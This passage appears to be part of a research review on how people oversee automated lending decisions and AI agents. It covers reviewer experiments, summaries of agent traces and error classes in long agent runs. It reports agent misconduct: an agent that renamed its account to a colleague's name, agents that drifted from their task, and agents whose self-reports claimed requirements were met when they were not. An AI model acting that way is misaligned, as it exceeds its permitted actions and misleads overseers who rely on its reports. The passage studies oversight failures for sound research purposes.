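Chen and colleagues tested this on data about homeowners who had applied for credit, with a simulated fraud score and credit score feeding into a simulated bank model. Explaining the bank model alone showed only that the two scores were very important. DeepSHAP traced their influence back to facts such as the time since the applicant's last late payment. Replacing the inputs that DeepSHAP ranked highest with neutral values changed the model's output about as much as replacing those ranked highest by the best methods that need access to all the models, and DeepSHAP was far faster. The test measured how well the method described the models and did not involve people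 looking for errors.

The method has several limits, most of which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It is exact if every model is linear but otherwise an approximation, and it lacks some of the mathematical guarantees of true Shapley values. They suggest that exact methods or interpretable models may be more appropriate for high-stakes decisions, though they doubt that either is feasible when several companies keep their models secret. The method also requires all the companies to cooperate and use the same comparison group.

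The explanation of a prediction depends on whom the person is compared with. Chen and colleagues explained a prediction of an older man's risk of death by comparing him first with the general population and then with other older men. His sex mattered in the first explanation but not in the second, where physical activity became much more important. Similarly, a lender could make an applicant's low income look more or less important by choosing whether to compare her with all its customers or only with people in her profession.

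Shapley values also do not show her what would have changed the decision. In the example with a score of 560, she would have scored exactly 600 and received the loan with the comparison person's debts. But her high debts have a Shapley value of −30, which makes it look as though lower debts would not have given her the 40 points she needed.

More importantly, a method that divides a score among its inputs does not check whether those inputs are accurate. Given the stranger's record, it would correctly attribute part of the applicant's low score to missed payments that were not hers. This explanation could help her notice the mistake, but nothing in the calculation would reveal it.

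In another experiment, closer to the task of detecting bad data, Chen and colleagues changed some participants' weights in health survey data from kilograms to pounds. The change was not easy to see when they attributed the model's predictions to its inputs. When they attributed its prediction errors instead, the change was visible among people who had died, but not clearly among those who had survived. Attributing errors requires knowing the true outcome, which a lender does not have for applicants it refused.

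### Classes of error in long agent runs

AI agents add problems that are hard to assign to one step. Wang and colleagues distinguish seven ways errors persist or spread during long runs. The table lists the five that matter most for a decision chain, with invented examples from lending. More than one can occur in the same run.

| Class | What happens | Example in lending | Failed runs (of 95) |
|---|---|---|---|
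| Repeated exposure | More operations create more opportunities for an error | The agent reads 30 documents instead of one | 38 |
| Contamination | The agent keeps something wrong and uses it again | The misread pay figure enters the income estimate | 74 |
| Drift | The agent departs from its goal, plan or rules | While verifying income, it begins to judge spending habits | 36 |
| Cascade | One error influences several later events | The low pay figure also triggers a fraud check and a lower credit limit | 23 |
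| External impact | Restoring the agent's earlier state does not undo the consequences | The agent reports suspected fraud to a shared database | 0 |

The other two classes are faults that missing information made hard to diagnose (44 runs) and running out of time or budget (18 runs). The counts cover only failures, so they do not show how common each problem is in ordinary use.

The formula 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ describes only repeated exposure. Contamination, which includes the misread payslip, was about twice as common in this sample, and reading more of the later steps does not help reviewers catch it. Drift may have no single faulty step. If every action follows sensibly from the one before, a reviewer who checks each action only against its predecessor could approve them all, so reviewers have to compare the actions with the original task. After a cascade, they must correct the first error and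 also find everything that depended on it.

The zero for external impact probably reflects the tasks. The agents answered questions and wrote programs in isolated environments, and in 92 of the runs they did nothing that affected a shared or outside system. Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a separate run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" instead of looking for him in the staff directory. It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Resetting the agent would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name.

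An agent that reported a loan applicant for fraud because of a misread payslip would cause a similar problem. The lender could correct its own file in a minute, but it would also have to find every company that had received the report.

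## Experiments on reviewing a single automated recommendation

The 60% detection rate in the calculations above was an assumption. Researchers measure how well people detect errors by giving them automated recommendations, some of them wrong, and recording which ones they follow. The simplest experiments present one recommendation at a time, along with the facts behind it.

### Professionals who could override an AI system

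The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with the kind of people who might review a loan refusal, recruiting 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, then played a game in which they received money and decided how much of it to return. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had got right or how much money the applicant had returned.

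Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, so a professional could see when gender had counted against an applicant.

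The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Those who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair system did not, and those who used the generic system favoured men, despite the warning and the visible grades.

Yet the professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion (a reluctance to use a machine's advice) and no overreliance. But a useful reviewer has to give good advice more weight than bad, and these professionals gave both the same modest weight. Even that weight was enough for the generic system to reverse the gender bias.

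Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that professionals overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. Their data support this less well, since personal preferences influenced choices about as much with either system as with none. The experiment does not provide a detection rate either, because it measured the average influence of the advice without classifying individual recommendations as right or wrong.

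In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been correct. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and biases, but the experiment did not test whether this helps.

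HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar experiment at the University of Washington. Participants chose three candidates to interview from a group of five, four of whom were equally qualified. The researchers simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, and participants' choices tended to reflect its bias.

### Legal files and difficult questions

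Reviewers did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. People checked whether cases met several requirements, and some had help from an AI assistant. The assistant was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement. People who used it followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them. The correct recommendations improved their accuracy by more than the wrong ones reduced it.

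*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model got 46 right and 76 wrong. When people saw the model's top two answers, they became much more accurate on the questions it had got right but made no meaningful gain on those it had got wrong. On these low-confidence questions, seeing the model's output led them to adopt its wrong answers more often than not.

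These results are compatible. A legal requirement is fairly narrow, and a reviewer may be able to check it against the case file. A question that is difficult for a model may also be difficult for a person, who then has little to check the model's answer against.

### An apartment with three bathrooms

Older experiments had already cast doubt on the idea that people notice a model's mistakes more easily if they can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predicted prices. Some also saw the model's formula, while others saw only its result. The model used either two facts about each apartment (the number of bathrooms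 and the floor area) or eight.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten New York apartments and then estimated the prices of 12 more. The first ten were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model priced these two far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The final apartment, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000.

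People who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who did not. For the other unusual apartment, which had a known sale price, people who saw the formula also made larger errors. A comparison group without any model estimated that apartment's price better than people who had one. For ordinary apartments, the model improved people's estimates, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced similar results.

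The formula did help people understand the model, and those who saw the version with two facts were best at predicting its prices. An applicant or reviewer might similarly understand the procedure a lender "actually applied", as the Court of Justice requires, and still miss a case that the procedure handles badly.

### Explanations for right and wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a weakness in earlier studies that had found explanations helpful. In nearly all of them, the AI alone was more accurate than a person making the final decision with its help. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. If the AI is that much better, anything that persuades people to follow it will improve their accuracy, even if they cannot tell good advice from bad.

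Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and those who passed a screening test did one of three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for 50 book reviews, or answering 20 reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions right. Some participants saw its recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short argument for an answer.

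On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's recommendation and confidence they reached 89%, better than people or the AI alone. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer did not change accuracy significantly (88%). On both the beer reviews and the law questions, the explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

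An invented example shows how an average can hide this. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy from 95% to 97% on the 42 correct recommendations and lowers it from 60% to 50% on the eight wrong ones. Overall accuracy barely changes, from 89.4% to 89.5%, but the detection rate falls by ten percentage points.

The exception was the book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less. They also tried explanations written by a person and explanations that gave reasons for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. Neither significantly improved overall accuracy.

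### Why a team can do worse than its AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples.

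The loss was slightly larger in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). It also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the team outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They found no significant effect from adding explanations.

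A reviewer can make a process less accurate even if she catches most of its errors. Suppose the software is wrong with probability e, and the reviewer has a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f. If she reverses every output she rejects, she corrects a share e × d of all cases and spoils a share (1 − e) × f. Her review improves accuracy only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 automated loan decisions, of which 50 are wrong. If she catches 60% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly overturns 4% of the correct ones, she corrects 30 decisions and spoils 38, leaving 58 wrong. At these rates, she would improve accuracy only if the software was wrong more than 6.25% of the time. A lender might still want her review if wrong refusals harm applicants far more than wrong approvals harm the lender, because accuracy counts both errors equally.

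Results from newer AI systems are similar. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with both people alone and AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The EDPS lists the belief that systems combining humans and machines work better as one of its myths about oversight.

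Unlike the older analysis, the newer one associates explanations with larger gains over people working alone. This does not show that explanations help people catch errors, because they could produce the same gains by persuading people to follow a more accurate AI. The association may also reflect other differences between the studies.

AI agents also did most of the work for the 2026 analysis. They narrowed 15,495 records to 2,403 by reading titles and abstracts, selected 420 papers and extracted the results. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that mistakes at early stages can affect all later ones. They checked 30 papers at each stage, which is too few to rule out a substantial error rate. Even if all 30 were correct, the true rate could be as high as about 9.5% at the usual 95% confidence level.

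### Shortcuts, overload and rare faults

People may rely too much on AI because they look for signs of quality that are easier to judge than accuracy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies finding that users of generative AI take a fluent style or the presence of citations as evidence that an answer is correct. Experts can also be misled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

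Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two other causes for the apartment results. The first is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have already seen. The second is information overload, in which people studying the formula may overlook the three bathrooms. They tested the second idea in their fourth experiment, with 800 participants. Some saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message led people to correct the model's prices more, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

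Such a warning could help a lender's employee if the software can recognise an unusual case. It might also make her suspicious of everything. To separate the two effects, researchers can calculate how well she distinguishes wrong outputs from correct ones:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. If a warning raises a reviewer's detection rate from 60% to 80% but also raises her false alarm rate from 5% to 15%, d′ stays at about 1.9. She has become more suspicious but no better at telling errors from correct outputs. Among 1,000 refusals with 20 errors, she would catch four more errors and wrongly reject 98 more correct refusals. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed the message only for apartments that the model had overpriced, so they did not measure whether it increased false alarms.

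Errors are also harder to find when they are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), whose own experiments concern language models, summarises research on human monitoring showing that people detect a signal less reliably as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. In most experiments on AI advice, the AI makes many errors, so participants don't face this problem.

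| Task | Outputs | Wrong outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer or book reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | 50 | 8 | 16% |
| Law school questions (Bansal and colleagues) | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Apartment prices (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, first experiment) | 12 | 2 large mistakes | 17% |
| Low-confidence questions (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*) | 122 | 76 | 62% |
| Loan refusals with misread payslips (invented example) | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

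Detection rates from these experiments may overstate how often reviewers would catch errors in a process where errors are rare. A person who accepted every recommendation about the beer reviews would be wrong one time in six and would soon notice, whereas an employee who confirmed every loan refusal would be right 98% of the time.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments used the wrong kind. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research as showing that explanations can stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions, but only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. On this view, overreliance is partly a reasonable response to the effort of checking.

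*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment in which people solved mazes with simulated AI advice, and wrong advice came with an explanation. A maze suits this question well because, if the explanation marks a route, anyone can trace it and see whether it hits a wall without solving the maze.

Highlighted phrases in a beer review are less useful as a check because they show evidence for only one answer. A reader still has to read the rest of the review to know whether the reviewer changed his mind at the end. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues found that highlighting evidence for both answers reduced overreliance somewhat, though it helped less when the AI was right.

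A lender could also make misread payslips quicker to find. If an employee needed two minutes to find and open each payslip, and one refusal in 50 contained a misread figure, she would spend 100 minutes for every error she found. If the screen showed an image of the pay line next to the extracted figure, and comparing them took five seconds, she would need about four minutes per error.

### Deciding before seeing the output

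Another remedy is to make reviewers reach their own view first, which is an example of cognitive forcing. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes cognitive forcing as deliberate friction that encourages people to think more critically about an AI's output.

In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 people to estimate the prices of all 12 apartments before they saw the model. Participants then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the formula corrected the two large mistakes about as well as people who did not. One possible reason is that they had already looked closely at each apartment and noticed the unusual number of bathrooms.

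This is weak evidence for the remedy because the researchers did not randomly assign people to decide first or second. They compared separate experiments, which also differed in other ways, such as the amount of practice. People in the earlier experiments had predicted the model's price before giving their own, which may have anchored them.

In a pilot, people estimated an apartment's price, saw the model's prediction and then moved on to the next apartment. Those who saw the simple formula soon gave first estimates closer to the model's, apparently because they had learned how it worked. An employee who uses the same scoring software for months might likewise form first opinions closer to its scores, which would make those opinions a less independent check.

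What the reviewer decides first also matters. An employee who judges whether the applicant can afford the loan before seeing the applicant's score of 560 may disagree with the software without knowing why. If the employee instead reads the monthly pay from the payslip before seeing the extracted €1,350, she finds the error directly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* gives some support for dividing the work this way. When participants answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers, their accuracy did not show the same sign of overreliance. But people have to do those parts themselves, so a lender saves less work.

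### Planting known errors

The EDPS checklist suggests planting errors to measure how many of them reviewers catch. The same errors might also keep reviewers alert.

The measurement can help estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the employees who caught 30 of 50 planted errors in the earlier example also found 12 real ones in the same files. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the files contained about 12 / 0.6 = 20 real errors, and the employees missed about eight. But with only 50 planted errors, the 95% range for the detection rate is roughly 46% to 74%, so the total number of real errors could be from 16 to 26.

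Planting errors also makes errors more common. If 1,000 refusals contain 20 real errors, adding 50 files with planted errors raises the share of faulty files from 2% to 6.7%. Since people detect common faults more reliably than rare ones, employees may catch a larger share of errors during the test than they would without it.

There is little evidence that planted errors keep reviewers alert. The closest result comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained defects with no obvious sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the defective task came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

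The numbers are small, and the experiment did not test a programme of planted errors. But if the effect fades that quickly, an occasional planted error would do little to help reviewers catch errors in later files. Telling reviewers about past mistakes may not be enough either, because participants were often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's outcomes did not correct this.

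### From one recommendation to a chain

With the three-bathroom apartment, unlike the misread payslip, participants had the correct facts on the screen, and the model used them badly. The equivalent of an upstream error would be an earlier step recording three bathrooms in an apartment that had one, with no floor plan for participants to check. A high detection rate in these experiments would therefore not show that people can find upstream errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this, because its participants received a record of many steps.

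Experiments also need a correct answer to count errors against, so Bansal and colleagues removed ambiguous reviews. Real reviewers do not have this advantage, especially when they judge fairness as well as accuracy. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where a company and its AI supplier may disagree about what result is fair. Without an agreed answer, it is difficult to show that the AI has unduly influenced a reviewer.

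Bansal and colleagues also told participants after every review whether they had been right, so they could learn when to distrust the AI. But a lender's employee who confirms a wrong refusal rarely finds out about the mistake.

Participants had little to lose by making mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid them between $1 and $2.50 regardless of accuracy, and the professionals in the European experiment earned about €4 to €6 on average. An employee who can lose her job has stronger reasons to be careful, but those reasons may not encourage her to look for errors. Her manager can trace a loss to her if she approves a loan that the software would have refused and the borrower does not repay it, whereas the lender sees no loss if she confirms a wrong refusal.

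## Experiments on reviewing records of many steps

An AI agent that looks up a price online may visit a dozen web pages and record every click. Someone checking its answer has to decide how much of that record, or trace, to read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how people do this in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research program whose agent operates a web browser, runs code and works with files. The trace contains the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users can edit the plan, take over the browser while the agent works, and approve or reject actions that cannot be undone.

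The researchers ran three studies with 12 participants each. All of them worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with AI agents, so they were probably better prepared than most people who review automated decisions.

### Guessed prices and recipes the agent never reached

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at the same time, because the researchers wanted to see how people supervise an agent while they are busy. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or failed for technical reasons.

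| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These results measure the person and the agent together, since participants could correct the agent or try again. They do not give a detection rate, which would require knowing how many mistakes the agent made before anyone stepped in.

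The aquarium task comes closest to providing one. In six attempts the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted such assumptions as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so a stricter count would have found more errors.

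The other two tasks went wrong in different ways. On the recipe website, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetizer section, though its heading was visible. In the one failed pizza order, the trace listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. A reviewer could have found either mistake by opening the website or the cart, but not by rereading the trace alone, just as rereading the income estimate would not reveal the misread payslip.

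Many participants concentrated on the final answer, and some opened the trace only if the answer looked unlikely. This works for absurd results, but a wrong monthly income of €1,350 would still look believable. Participants also did not always check the problems they noticed. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Most participants found the trace too long or repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back to a point they had missed.

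### Three ways to summarise a trace

In the second study, 12 people looked at runs the agent had already finished and judged whether its answers were correct. Eight of them had taken part in the first study. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand, and participants could also open the full trace at any time.

| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers identified | Right judgement on correct answers | Average time |
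|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | The answer in prose, with links to screenshots that supported it | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | The requirements for a correct answer, ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

This study is weak evidence for the specification, despite its clear lead. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Even if those judgements were independent, the 95% range would be about 22% to 59% for the flowchart and 45% to 81% for the specification. Each summary also had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer, so the flowchart's errors may have been harder to find. People who used the specification spent about a third longer on each answer, and might have found more errors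 for that reason alone.

The agent in this study used GPT-4o, which was already old when the paper appeared in February 2026. Newer models may make mistakes that are harder to notice. Participants could also answer that they did not have enough information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks.

The list of assumptions is still a promising idea for decision chains. In the earlier example where the lender used a stranger's record, every explanation of a step was true, but none of the explanations included the possibility that the record belonged to someone else. A list of assumptions could include "record 4471 belongs to the applicant, based on her name and birth date", so the reviewer would know what to check. The list would help less with the misread payslip, because the software would treat €1,350 as something it had read rather than assumed.

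### Why a reasonable process misled people

Six participants in the second study said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Participants detected errors least often with the flowchart, which displayed the process most prominently.

A sensible process is some evidence that an answer is right, since an agent that searches in the wrong place will probably fail. But it is weak evidence if most failed runs look sensible too. Suppose 90 of 100 correct runs and 80 of 100 wrong runs follow a reasonable plan. Seeing a reasonable plan should then lower a reviewer's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong only from 50% to 47% (80 out of 170). The agent on the recipe website had a reasonable plan and visited the right page, but didn't scroll far enough. The loan chain follows the same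 sensible order whether or not the software reads the payslip correctly.

A larger experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), had similar results. In a simulation, 248 people used agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents first made a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much users took part at each stage. People were easily misled into trusting plans that merely seemed plausible. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users helped carry it out where necessary. A reviewer who approves a plan therefore still needs to check how the agent carries it out.

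Some participants in the Magentic-UI study accepted a wrong answer because the screen showed supporting material for it. Others did not open all the screenshots, or thought they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something important.

Hiding the process caused a different problem. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. One said the specification left the context "very torn apart". Another explained that an early error makes everything after it unreliable, and that this was hard to see when the citation summary changed the order of the steps.

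A reviewer of a decision chain needs to know which results depend on which. If she learns that the €1,350 is wrong, she can see from the order of the steps that the income estimate, the score and the refusal all need correcting. A checklist with separate ticks for income, debts and payment history does not show these dependencies. Participants seem to have recognised the trade-off, since on average they ranked the full trace as the best tool for checking answers but liked it least.

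### A faster interface that found no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace in a new interface. Users could select a requirement or an assumption to jump to the relevant text and screenshots. The agent now used GPT-5. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers balanced the order of the tasks and interfaces.

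The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, the measure Vaccaro and colleagues used for human-AI teams, and treated 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when a participant found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Share of all judgements that were right | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
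| Confidence when a participant missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The negative value for time means that participants were faster with the new interface, but the interval includes zero, so the gain could be due to chance. The interval for accuracy is wide enough to be compatible with a large improvement or a medium-sized loss. Only the interval for the increase in confidence narrowly excludes zero.

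The published averages imply that participants found 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. The small gain in overall accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms, which fell from two of 24 correct answers to none. A lender with similar results would waste less time on sound refusals but miss just as many errors.

The increase in confidence could make it harder to tell which files need a second review. When participants accepted an answer with the ordinary trace, their average confidence was 5.05 if the answer was correct and 3.64 if it was wrong. A lender could use this difference by sending files to a second reviewer whenever the first felt unsure. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 for correct answers and 4.82 for wrong ones, so a second reviewer would no longer receive the files that needed attention. The averages for wrong answers come from only 11 missed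 errors with each interface, so another experiment should test whether the effect is real.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if it had not. A lender's screen could similarly show a tick beside "income taken from payslip" when the income did come from the payslip but the figure was wrong.

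Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify. Nine of the 12 looked at parts with a clear right answer, such as calculations, and some missed an error elsewhere in the process. One participant could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should have.

The design may still have value, even though it did not clearly improve accuracy. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. A lender's employee with many files to review would rarely have time to redo the work herself. Participants in this study also checked answers to factual questions, often against public websites, whereas she would be reviewing decisions about people. She could not use a website to check whether a payslip shows €1,350 or €3,150, and would need documents about the applicant.

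### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

Long traces are only one reason people miss an agent's mistakes. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who knew at least basic Python supervised an agent that wrote one short function per task. The agent's code was correct in two of each person's six tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. Their instructions stated that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

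Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost unrelated to success. In the first round of tasks, it averaged 4.30 when participants had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not.

The researchers followed what happened in each of the 71 cases.

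| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required automatic ones | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect in that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without following this route. The biggest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 cases, people made only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work.

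For instance, one task required a function that added up a customer's charges and subtracted refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the balance should then be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not, although cancellations were also part of the task. For the loan, comparing the income with the applicant's bank statements is like entering the refund, while recalculating the score is like running the supplied example again.

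In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not understand what it meant. Wang and colleagues, who cite the experiment, describe something similar in AI agents. In 19 of the failed runs they studied, an agent acknowledged evidence that contradicted its error but carried on as before.

Each task involved only one short function, so participants did not have to search through hundreds of steps. They still missed most of the defects, which suggests that shorter traces alone would not make review reliable. But the researchers had planted these defects so that the automatic checks would miss them, and success varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The 39% average is therefore a poor guide to how many errors people would catch in other work.

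Better programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no noticeable difference. This suggests that a lender should choose reviewers who understand payslips and credit records over those who are just used to the software.

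Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the correction, so the difference does not show that doubling review time would double the detection rate.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks addressed the requirements, and they recognised more of the defects. Every participant received the feedback, so the improvement may have come from the feedback or from familiarity with the tasks.

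Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more useful than their confidence. They rated themselves higher on average when they had fixed the defect. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten gave themselves a higher rating for the one they fixed. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others. A lender could therefore compare an employee's rating for one file with her usual ratings, but should not use the ratings to decide which employee is the most careful.

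### Longer traces and live supervision

Other research suggests that errors are harder to find in longer records. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) studied how often people should confirm an agent's work during tasks with several steps. Participants found problems harder to locate as the list of actions grew. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looked for errors in a language model's written reasoning and complained that it was long, repetitive and poorly organised. They lost track when the model corrected itself or returned to an earlier point. Some examined the initial plan, others the key results, and others any passage where the model repeated itself. Several verified steps by searching the web or relying on their own knowledge.

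These findings describe how difficult people found the work, so a lender cannot tell from them how much its employees' detection rate would fall if a trace grew from 20 steps to 200.

Watching an agent live avoids reading a long record afterwards but requires constant attention. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or unfavourable default settings. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the page changed quickly. Supervision still reduced the harm from manipulative designs, largely because participants stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. A cautious reviewer can prevent errors this way without identifying them, but may also stop runs that would have ended well.

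*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) mentions another comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers. The oversight method had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on how well they corrected them. If that holds for other agents, preventing errors may be easier than helping people repair them.

*When Should Users Check?* suggests grouping the actions in a hierarchy, so that a reviewer can inspect large groups first and open only the suspicious one. The time needed to find an error might then grow with the logarithm of the trace's length. Suppose one of 64 steps introduced an error that remained in all later results. A reviewer who read the steps in order would examine about 32 on average. If she checked the result halfway through, then halfway through the faulty half, and so on, she would need six checks.

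However, this works only if she can tell at each point whether the result is right. She would need the payslip, for example, to see that the income estimate is wrong and that she can ignore everything after it. Otherwise, every intermediate result would look correct. Group summaries can also hide mistakes in individual actions, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with Magentic-UI. The method is therefore best suited to a contested decision, where the applicant has already identified a wrong fact and the reviewer wants to know where it entered the chain.

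### When a better display helped

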